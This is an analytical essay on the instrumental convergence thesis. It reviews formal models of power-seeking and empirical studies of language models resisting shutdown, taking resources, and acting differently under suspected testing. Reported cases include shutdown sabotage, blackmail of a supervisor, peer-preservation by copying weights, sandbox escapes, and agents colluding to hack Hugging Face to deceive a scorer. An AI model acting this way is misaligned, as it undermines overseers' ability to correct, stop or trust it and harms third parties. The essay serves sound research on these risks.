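Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A way of ranking branches is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two branches as the lower-ranked one, *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch, and *absolutely* convergent if it chooses that branch with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets his conditions.

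### More power as a wider range of lotteries

An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He tries several ways of making "wider" precise:

| Definition | When one branch gives more power than another | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the other does, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | From any lottery the other branch offers, it also allows a small shift of probability from any outcome to any other | Absolute |
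| Permuted inclusion | It would satisfy the first definition if we swapped the names of some outcomes | Weak |

The coffee and tea machines illustrate inclusion. A second example illustrates interiority. The only outcomes are coffee, tea and water, and the robot can either choose one or use a machine that dispenses each with a probability of one in three. Choosing lets the robot get whatever it likes best, whereas the machine might dispense something else. The robot will therefore choose for itself unless it likes all three equally, even if it likes coffee only slightly more than tea.

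Permuted inclusion lets us compare branches that offer different things. A machine that offers coffee or tea is more powerful in this sense than one that offers only water, because we could rename water as coffee. But the definition doesn't guarantee that a random agent is more likely to choose the more powerful branch. Tarsney's counterexample works like this:

| Machine | Coffee | Tea | Water |
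|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second machine, left button | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second machine, right button | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

If we swapped the names of coffee and tea, the first machine would do exactly what the second machine's left button does. The second machine gives more power because it also has another button. But robots that prefer coffee to tea use the first machine, and robots that prefer tea use the second, so a random robot is equally likely to use either. The extra button helps only robots that would have used the second machine anyway. Tarsney recovers strict convergence by combining the renaming with interiority.

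### Survival, information and resources

These definitions don't mention any of the drives, so Tarsney has to show how each one fits. A destroyed agent can't influence anything, so it has only one lottery available. He supposes that an agent that survives could get that same lottery by doing nothing, and would normally have others too. By inclusion, a random agent is more likely to choose survival.

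He calls it a slight idealisation to assume that an idle agent gets the same outcome as a destroyed one, but the assumption is important. A robot that wants its building to use no electricity can't get what it wants by staying on and doing nothing. In a grand-world decision, even a robot without this goal might care whether it was idle or destroyed. The assumption is safer for a goal such as delivering coffee, which doesn't depend on the robot's own condition.

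Information fits the definitions well. An agent that learns something for free can always ignore it and do what it would have done before, so learning never removes a lottery and often adds some. If coffee and tea are under two identical covers, a robot that picks without looking has a 50% chance of coffee. A robot that looks first can be certain of getting coffee, or can still toss a coin. In practice, looking may not be free, because it may take time or reveal the robot's interest.

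Money, energy and computing power fit these definitions less easily. Tarsney suggests that more of them could bring a robot closer to any end it might have, which would increase its power in the sense of interiority. He admits that this requires considerable idealisation. A robot that buys a better motor has spent money it could have used for something else, and a robot that accumulates money loses the possibility of never having owned any. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney thinks that inclusion and interiority will rarely, if ever, rank the options. He regards the definitions as useful approximations, like economists' models of endlessly repeated games.

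### Whether power is useful by definition

Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without cost, more of it would be useful to you by definition. Birthday candles that cost you nothing, or the ability to dance the Macarena, would be useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes from this that a superintelligence will acquire them.

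His objection also bears on conflict with people. If an agent's power is relative to its own ends, we can't recognise its power without knowing those ends, and we have no reason to assume that its gain would be our loss. If power instead means having more options, the claim that power is useful is no longer true by definition, and so no longer certain. Gallow mentions that having more options takes more thought and may make others resentful.

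Tarsney answers that his propositions are elementary but not empty, and points out that his definitions, unlike Gallow's, don't depend on what the agent wants. We can check, without knowing what the robot likes, that one machine offers coffee and tea and another offers only coffee. This is a good answer to the charge of tautology. But Tarsney's agents don't have to spend effort on deliberation, so the point about long menus still applies to real agents.

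He also argues that the results predict what an agent would give up for power. Suppose a robot values coffee at 1, tea at 0.5 and water at 0. A machine that dispenses each with equal probability is worth 0.5 to it. The robot could try to reach a machine that lets it choose, but with probability p it fails and gets water. Trying is worth 1 − p, so the robot will try if p is below 0.5. An agent whose gain in power satisfies the definition of interiority will always accept *some* risk for it, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes.

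The acceptable risk can be very small, though. Suppose the first machine gives the robot coffee 98% of the time, and tea and water 1% of the time each. That machine is worth 0.985, so the robot will try for the other machine only if the chance of failure is below 1.5%. Absolute convergence means that every such agent wants the extra power, but an agent that can already get most of what it wants may want it only slightly.

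*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises another philosophical objection. It argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that neither of two leading accounts can support the dangerous conclusions. Gallow and Tarsney avoid part of this problem by comparing options directly. They only ask which tool a random agent would take, so they don't have to decide whether a screwdriver promotes building a shelf when a drill is also available.

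### When options can't be ranked

Tarsney's definitions leave many pairs of branches unranked, and he proves that no definition can rank them all. A complete ranking can't be even weakly convergent if it also has to predict which branch a random agent is more likely to choose whenever it ranks one above another. The proof uses two kinds of influence over an uncertain outcome. Here is a version with ten possible prizes:

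| | One prize is worth 0 and the others 1 | One prize is worth 1 and the others 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one prize, and draw from the other nine | 1 | 0.11 |
| Make one prize three times as likely as each of the others | 0.92 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to remove the one prize it dislikes, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of getting the one prize it likes. If we know nothing about how desires arise, we can't say which agent is more likely, or which kind of influence a random agent would choose. Tarsney concludes that any definition of power based only on first principles will either leave some options unranked or fail to predict what agents do.

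The problem shrinks when one option offers *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that ability could avoid the prize it dislikes and get the one it likes, so no other position is better. Absolute power is probably impossible, but coming close to it is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents that have a good chance of such power, unless they already expect to do well without it or would lose too much by trying. Instrumental convergence predicts much less about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power means giving up other things, such as a quiet life.

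Even absolute power doesn't have to come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all want the same toppings and are so meek that they would accept whatever anyone else suggested, so each of them has absolute power over the order. People usually want different things and don't always give way, in which case one agent's power does limit another's. Tarsney leaves open exactly when seeking power would mean taking it from others.

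### Where Gallow and Tarsney disagree

The models differ most clearly over what an agent can care about. Tarsney's robot cares only about which drink it ends up with. Gallow's Sia might prefer coffee from one machine to coffee from another, or a surprise to a drink she picked herself. This makes less difference than we might expect. If Sia's scores all come from the same bell curve, the chances that each agent takes the wider range of options are:

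| Choice | Tarsney's agent | Sia |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee or tea, against coffee alone | 75% | 67% |
| Any of ten drinks, against one of the ten | 95% | 91% |
| Any of three drinks, against one dispensed at random | 100% | 81% |

Only the certainty in the last row disappears. Tarsney anticipates this and accepts that an agent with preferences about its own actions might refuse power even when having it would lead to better outcomes, so no goal would be absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is as likely to be attracted to power for its own sake as averse to it, so he expects the weaker results to still hold.

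In Gallow's grand worlds, the randomly drawn utility function could also be that of a robot that only wants to perform one exact series of twitches. Random agents still tend to keep more choices open, because other functions that reward what the robot could do later balance functions like that one. The bias therefore requires an agent that compares possible futures and knows which choices lead to them, but the agent need not have a single goal.

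Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the thesis has to establish. Gallow concludes that it doesn't show that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Tarsney asks whether random agents have any tendency to seek power, and remarks that a 50% chance of such a tendency in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Both can be right, because a tendency to seek power can be a good reason for precautions even if it falls far short of making catastrophe likely.

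Tarsney counts survival and resources as forms of power, subject to his idealisations, while Gallow finds no general bias towards either. Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false because there are decisions in which a random agent is no more likely than not to pursue most of the things on Bostrom's list. But Bostrom claimed only that these things are useful in a wide range of situations, so a few exceptions don't refute him. Settling the matter would require saying which decisions a superintelligence is likely to face, and Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to them.

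Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne leave open how strong these arguments are. Citing Gallow, they note that some of the traditional arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals. Like Thorstad, they distinguish wanting power from wanting it strongly enough to cause a catastrophe, and they compare an AI to a state that seeks power without destroying all its competitors.

Thorstad concludes more broadly from Gallow's paper that nobody can derive dangerous power-seeking from almost no assumptions about an agent. He thinks the argument also needs premises about how the system works, how well it can learn values and what environment it was trained in. Tarsney's negative result supports this, since even the choice between two kinds of influence depends on where the agent's desires came from. Tarsney says that future agents might predictably have values that make them uninterested in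 power. He suggests that it would be most informative to calculate how often an agent seeks power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off, but this requires a realistic account of which desires training tends to produce.

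## Experiments on shutdown and resource use in language models

We can't work out from first principles which desires training produces, so researchers give language models a chance to avoid shutdown or take resources, and record what the models do. The results are hard to interpret because several causes can produce the same behaviour.

### What a test has to separate

Suppose a coding agent receives a request to stop while it is fixing a bug, and it carries on working. There are at least five possible explanations:

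- *Self-protection as a means.* The agent has worked out that it can't fix the bug while it is off.
- *Finishing the task.* It takes the next step towards a fix without considering whether it will stay on.
- *Unclear instructions.* The user has asked for a finished fix and also for a stop, and hasn't said which matters more.
- *A familiar story.* The agent learned from text that includes many tales of computers refusing to shut down, and its situation resembles one.
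- *A trained habit.* During training, agents that kept going got higher scores.

Omohundro argues that AI systems will tend to protect themselves as a means to their goals. To find out whether this or another explanation of a model's behaviour is right, a researcher has to change the test and see whether the behaviour changes.

| Explanation | Change to the test | What should happen if the explanation is right |
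|---|---|---|
| Self-protection as a means | Another agent will finish the job after the shutdown | The agent stops resisting |
| Finishing the task | The shutdown comes later, and preventing it would interrupt the work now | The agent keeps working and ignores the threat |
| Unclear instructions | The user says plainly that stopping comes first | The agent stops resisting |
| A familiar story | The consequences stay the same, but nothing in the situation suggests fiction | The agent resists less |
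| A trained habit | The consequences stay the same, but the shutdown takes an unfamiliar form | The agent resists less |

The most useful change to these experiments for testing the AI drives thesis is to vary whether shutdown would block the agent's goal. Suppose an agent assigned to fix a bug resists shutdown in 30% of runs when shutdown would leave the bug unfixed, and in 2% when a colleague is ready to fix it. Its resistance would then depend on whether shutdown blocked its goal. If it resisted in 30% of runs in both cases, it would have some other reason to stay on, or no reason at all.

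Testing whether clearer instructions stop an agent from resisting shutdown is less decisive. They would stop an agent that had misunderstood the user, and they might also stop one that had understood perfectly and wanted to stay on to finish the job, but cared even more about obeying.

### Stop requests in the middle of a job

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, tested seven recent models in situations close to everyday use. They took records of an agent at work, cut them off partway through, added a stop request and let a model respond. The tasks came from bug reports in real software projects, difficult command-line jobs, and recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. With 50 tasks of each kind, six stop requests and ten points of interruption, they ran 63,000 tests across the seven models.

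An agent that obeyed every message telling it to stop would be easy to sabotage, since anyone could hide such a message in a file. The researchers therefore let the agents check whether a request carried the operator's signature. An agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check. Issuing another command for the task instead counted as failing to stop.

| Model | Bug reports | Command line | Developer sessions | Command line, no signature check |
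|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 23.0% |

Across all seven models, agents failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on bug reports, 3.6% on the command line and 1.4% in developer sessions. The developer-session figure comes from a smaller run, with 300 responses per model, in which agents could not check who had sent the request to stop.

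The high figures in that column may partly reflect sensible caution. When the researchers hid unauthorised stop requests in the data that agents were reading, Qwen ignored all 32, Fable 5 ignored 31, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. A model that disregards unsigned messages will resist planted requests like these but will also ignore genuine ones. Qwen's 47.5% is therefore weak evidence of a drive for self-preservation.

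Distrust can't explain all the failures, though. In about 61% of the failures in developer sessions, the agent had already checked the signature and learned that the request was genuine. Some agents wrote that the task came first, or that they had nearly finished. When warned that it had used 95% of its budget and told to stop at once, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In 18.5% of the failures in developer sessions, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake than resistance. In over half the failures on bug reports, the agent gave no reason, and the reasons that models do give may not be the real ones.

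One of the six requests told the agent that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes, so there was nothing left to finish. On all three kinds of task, agents failed to stop least often after this request, as we would expect if they carry on in order to get the job done. In developer sessions, they failed to stop in 2.7% of tests after a plain request, 0.4% after an emergency halt from a human overseer and 0.3% after a cancellation. The emergency halt left the task as worth finishing as before, so the wording of the request may matter too.

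The timing of the failures on bug reports also suggests an interest in finishing. The failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of a record to 1.2% near the end, where agents more often wrote that they were almost done. The chess robot, by contrast, has most reason to resist when it has a long future to protect. On the command line, the rate peaked around the middle and then fell, partly because Qwen treated the requests with less suspicion.

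Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could get a perfect score by talking its operator out of ever sending a stop request. Their tests start when the request arrives, so they can't detect an agent that plans ahead to prevent it.

### Palisade's maths problems

Palisade Research gave models a chance to interfere with the shutdown itself. In a study first published in 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it was told that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

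Thorstad reports that the three most capable models in the study, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction was to comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Palisade also found that some models resisted more often when the instructions included a warning that the model would never run again.

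Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a post from July 2025, offers a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. The model has two instructions from the same user, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and can't tell which one to break. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied what it was told, with these results over 1,000 runs of each version:

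| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying comes before every other instruction, and this is how to do it | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after someone wipes it | 100% |
| It should shut down only after submitting its answers | 100% |

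These figures use a stricter standard than Palisade's. A model that looked through some files before complying counted as a failure, so Gemini's 7% doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The advice on how to comply also mattered, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing when it should have asked for the next problem. The clearer instructions also removed all resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs.

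The threat of replacement had no observable effect in this experiment, but the model was also given a clear order to comply. The result shows that the order outweighed any drive to avoid replacement, but not that the drive was absent, so it is compatible with Palisade's finding about models told they would never run again. Perfect compliance in 1,000 runs also doesn't rule out rare resistance. A model that resisted an average of once in 500 runs would have about a 14% chance of complying in all 1,000.

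Researchers at Palisade reply that they never claimed the models had a survival drive. They agree with DeepMind that the models resisted largely to complete their task. They put less weight on the clearer instructions, because anyone who searches long enough can find a wording that removes a behaviour, and probably another that brings it out. They therefore think readers should ask how hard the experimenters had to look. They say they found the resistance in about the second thing they tried. When they told models that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others, some still resisted. DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions and confirmed that they worked less well than its own.

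Neither side's position counts against the AI drives thesis, since even the chess robot does not value survival for its own sake and stays on only to win more games. A commenter on DeepMind's post similarly argues that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is already following the logic of instrumental convergence, even if it puts instructions first when they are clear. A co-author replies that this is a narrow kind of convergence, tied to a task that someone has just set, whereas the general kind would be a tendency, built up through training, for the model to preserve itself whatever the task. The commenter expects a model to move from the narrow kind to the general kind just by thinking harder and noticing how many tasks the same reasoning covers.

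In the experiment where shutdown came after the models had answered and the task was complete, all three models let the researchers shut them down every time. The chess robot with only today's game to win behaved the same way. DeepMind's results therefore fit an agent with a small goal that ends when the job does. They show no sign of a further goal that would give the model a reason to protect itself between jobs, which the more alarming predictions require.

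### Shortcuts to money and computing power

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied whether a shortcut was useful, a comparison that Palisade's experiment lacked. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running although its team is short of credits. It can scale down other services, ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use someone else's computing account or to tamper with controls that would shut down the machine the agent is working on.

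Each task came in eight versions. With ten models and three repetitions, this made 1,680 runs, and agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Six of the versions are enough to show the pattern:

| Version | Runs in which agents took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Forbidden, with the approved route open | 4 of 210 (1.9%) |
| Forbidden, with the approved route open and critical stakes | 4 of 210 (1.9%) |
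| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 of 210 (6.7%) |
| Permitted and useful | 17 of 210 (8.1%) |
| Permitted but useless | 1 of 210 (0.5%) |
| Forbidden, with the approved route blocked | 37 of 210 (17.6%) |

The two versions that permitted the shortcut provide the clearest evidence. Agents took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. The rules were the same in both versions, so disobedience can't explain the difference, and the agents were evidently responding to what the shortcut would achieve. This is much less than breaking rules to gain resources, but sensitivity to consequences is part of Omohundro's argument, and a reflex wouldn't show it.

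Blocking the approved route had the largest effect. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later check of the records confirmed as shortcuts aimed at the task, the agent tried that route before breaking a rule. When one budget task left a shortfall of 500 credits, GLM-5.1 took exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 met the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 acquired resources in this run, but only what the task required, whereas the chess robot would have kept taking credits for as long as more credits meant more wins.

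Raising the stakes made no difference, which is odd if these agents weigh success against their reluctance to break a rule. Like the bank guard with a fixed dislike of stealing, they should break the rule once they value success enough. Either the word "critical" didn't change how much the models valued success, or they weren't making this kind of calculation. With only four shortcuts in each version, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

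A small follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests that the behaviour is easy to reduce. In 18 runs with the approved route blocked, the models took the shortcut 13 times. A reminder of the policy lowered this to four, as did an approved way to report that they were stuck. An agent with no approved way to report failure may therefore seem more determined to gather resources than it is.

Yufei He and colleagues asked in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify the benchmark as measuring a mixture of what models can do and what they choose to do. A single case of copying can show that a model can come up with the idea, but testing the thesis requires knowing how often models act on it when they have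 other ways to make money.

### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's agentic misalignment study of 2025 produced a well-known example of a model resisting shutdown. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Explicit warnings against harmful behaviour didn't reliably prevent such responses.

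The set-up resembles a thriller, with a deadline, a secret and a victim, so a model that had learned how such stories go might produce the blackmail without pursuing a goal. The study also tried to separate the threat of replacement from a conflict over goals, and models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced only the threat. This fits poorly with the explanation that they were protecting a goal. If a successor would carry on the same work, a goal-directed agent loses nothing by being replaced, as the chess robot calculation showed. Blackmail in that situation would point to a learned story, a habit or a preference for its own survival.

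*Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues in which a model has to decide whether a company should replace its current software with a newer system. The model is the current software in one version and the newer system in the other. It shows bias if it makes up switching costs when it would be replaced, then dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement. The facts are the same in both versions, so only the role can explain the difference. However, the benchmark measures what a model argues for, and a model that argues for its own retention might still do nothing to prevent its removal.

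Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* discusses findings that models also protect one another. They inflated another model's scores, tampered with shutdown mechanisms or copied its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to save it from shutdown, often with no explicit incentive. Instrumental reasoning could explain this if the other model was useful for the task. Where it wasn't, the behaviour looks more like loyalty learned from human writing. Human writing might also account for some apparent self-protection, because people in books plead for their own lives at least as often as for their friends' lives.

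### What "most agents" means when models differ

The differences between models are often larger than the effects that researchers set out to measure. Anthropic tests its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to contain an agent but has gaps in this case. The company recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports the results:

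| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The average across the three models is 15%, which is not close to the rate for any of them. Someone who had tested only Mythos 5 might have concluded that capable agents tend to take whatever access they can find, while testing only the other two might have suggested the opposite. The overall rate in *Instrumental Choices* is similarly unrepresentative. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, and without these two models the rate falls from 5.1% to 2.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

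These samples are weak evidence for a claim about most agents. They contain a few models from a few companies, which train them in similar ways and change them in response to bad results, and they leave out all the models that people could build but haven't. Thorstad makes a related complaint about Palisade's study, in which one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, accounts for most of the resistance that persisted after a plain instruction to comply. But the runs without that instruction are more relevant to the AI drives thesis, which is about what happens when nothing counteracts the drives. The three most capable models all resisted in those runs.

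The Anthropic figures count against a simple link between capability and the drives. Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessor at finding software bugs, a skill that should help it notice gaps in a sandbox, yet it went outside the sandbox far less often. Bostrom expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise what would be useful to them, and Mythos 5.2 may recognise it but not act on it. Anthropic's training may have counteracted the drive, but a defender of the thesis would need separate evidence of that. Researchers could look for such evidence by running the same scenarios on versions of the model saved before and after each stage of training.

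### Training resistance in or out

Early evidence suggested that training could make the problem worse. Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more reinforcement learning from human feedback expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026). The 2023 evidence came from questionnaires, so it concerned what models wrote about shutdown. The 2026 paper asks a small Qwen model to choose between continuing and stopping, and cautions that choosing to continue doesn't demonstrate a motive to survive.

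Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, show how such a response could arise without any motive. They searched automatically for sets of training examples that look ordinary but give a model some unrelated behaviour. Resisting shutdown was one of their eight targets. A typical set had about 150 prompts and answers. They trained a small model on each set, asked it questions related to the target behaviour and had another model grade the replies. They kept a set only if the behaviour became clearly more common.

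The search produced 6,575 such sets across the eight behaviours, and many of them had the same effect on models of other sizes and from other developers. Machine learning researchers read examples from 64 of the sets and correctly picked out a behaviour the data induced in 63% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A frontier language model was correct in 86%. A developer could therefore accidentally add a tendency to resist shutdown, and people checking the data might not notice.

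This makes the trained-habit explanation much more plausible, since the models in these experiments didn't have to work out that shutdown would block a goal. But Ye and colleagues searched for data with this effect, so the number of sets they found can't be used to estimate how common it is in the data that companies use. They also graded models on their answers to questions rather than on their actions. A model that writes that it would resist shutdown may still stop when an operator tells it to, and *ShutdownMod* shows how much results can vary between settings even when researchers measure actions.

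Training can also work in the other direction. Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between longer and shorter games, and the fall from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 suggests that a company can change such behaviour within a product line. If a modest amount of data can push a model either way, its response to shutdown depends heavily on its training history, and capability alone is a poor basis for predicting whether it will resist or comply.

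### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes an evaluation in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The low rate at which the model left its sandbox could therefore reflect either good conduct or caution in case it was being watched.

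A model's overall rate of rule-breaking can differ greatly from its rate when it believes the situation is real. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 runs and breaks a rule in three, an overall rate of 3%. If it suspected a test in all three, it never broke a rule when it believed the situation was real. If it suspected a test in none of them, it broke a rule in three of the four runs it believed were real, or 75%.

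Anthropic examined its models' internal activity for signs that they treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company gives almost no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even in which direction.

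A model's suspicion that it is being tested can bias the results in either direction. In DeepMind's version of the maths experiment, Gemini often wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle, and that the real challenge might be to finish the problems despite it. This happened in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply at once, and in 89% of the failures that remained after the researchers had told it to comply. Suspicion may have made Gemini look more resistant to shutdown than it would be in ordinary use, but a model that expects its examiners to reward obedience would look less resistant.

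Researchers can make tests harder to recognise. Biyani and colleagues used two other models as judges to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark tasks scored about 0.95 or higher once they included a stop request, while the developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use. The models under test might detect cues that the judges missed. But agents failed to stop in the developer sessions at a rate between those of the two benchmarks, so there is no sign that realism alone reveals much hidden resistance.

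*Instrumental Choices* found only 11 clear mentions of a test in the transcripts of 1,680 runs, and in ten of those 11 cases the agent didn't take the shortcut. The search could detect a model's suspicion only if the model had put it into words. AISI reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it suspects. A more direct experiment would change the model's suspicion, for instance by suppressing the internal activity that represents a test, and then offer the model the same off switch again.

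## AI agents that took resources outside their tasks

Incidents are unplanned, whereas researchers running a shutdown experiment decide beforehand what an agent can do and what will count as resistance. An incident report is more like a medical case report, such as a doctor's description of a patient who fainted after taking a new drug. The doctor may notice details that a trial would miss, but can't say how many other patients would faint or whether this one would have fainted anyway.

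The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI models under evaluation left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it left out some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough compute to run for days. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

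METR, which evaluates AI agents, investigated the incident with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

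OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test included 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct code for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they had got the code. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and broke into Hugging Face largely to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes they already had. The attack did not raise their scores.

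The attack was still instrumental despite this mistake. Similarly, a chess robot that robbed a bank to pay for lessons would be taking the money to get better at chess, even if the lessons were useless.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about what would help with their own task and began to seek access, information and credentials, such as passwords, because these might be useful to the group. One agent wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Omohundro would expect almost any agent to want such resources.

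METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and classify their motives. An agent could have more than one.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' work | 89 |
| Wider interest in infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
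| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 agents acted mainly to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. So a wider interest in access, though common, could have been the main motive for only about ten.

These counts are rough. METR had no time to check them carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did the reading, had taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. OpenAI could also remove material from METR's report before publication. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the LessWrong post about the report, argues that such an investigation should not be called independent. METR took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, and says it has marked any removal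 that mattered to its conclusions.

### A narrow goal or a trained habit

Some experts objected to headlines saying that the models had gone rogue. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the agent did what OpenAI had asked, and cheated to do it. In *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote with Armstrong and Sotala about Omohundro's paper, similarly says that the models followed their goal in an unexpected way but never departed from it.

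Scott Alexander replies in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that people always expected misalignment to work this way. In the usual thought experiment, an AI that turns the world into paperclips is also doing what it was told. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, combines the two views in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). It classes the break-in as unauthorised resource acquisition, but thinks the agents were focused on their task and had no broader goal.

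For the AI drives thesis, it doesn't matter that the agents kept to their assignment, since Omohundro's robot never departs from chess either.

Unclear instructions explain less of the agents' behaviour here than they did in DeepMind's shutdown tests. The agents had instructions to use only the specified weakness, and many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

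OpenAI itself puts more weight on training. It names four patterns: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. According to its technical report, OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents. Training had also rewarded some of the behaviour directly. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the computer it was working on, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

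Training can reinforce an action even when it serves no purpose. Alexander gives the example of GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1 during about 5% of unrelated requests. An agent might collect passwords out of a similar habit.

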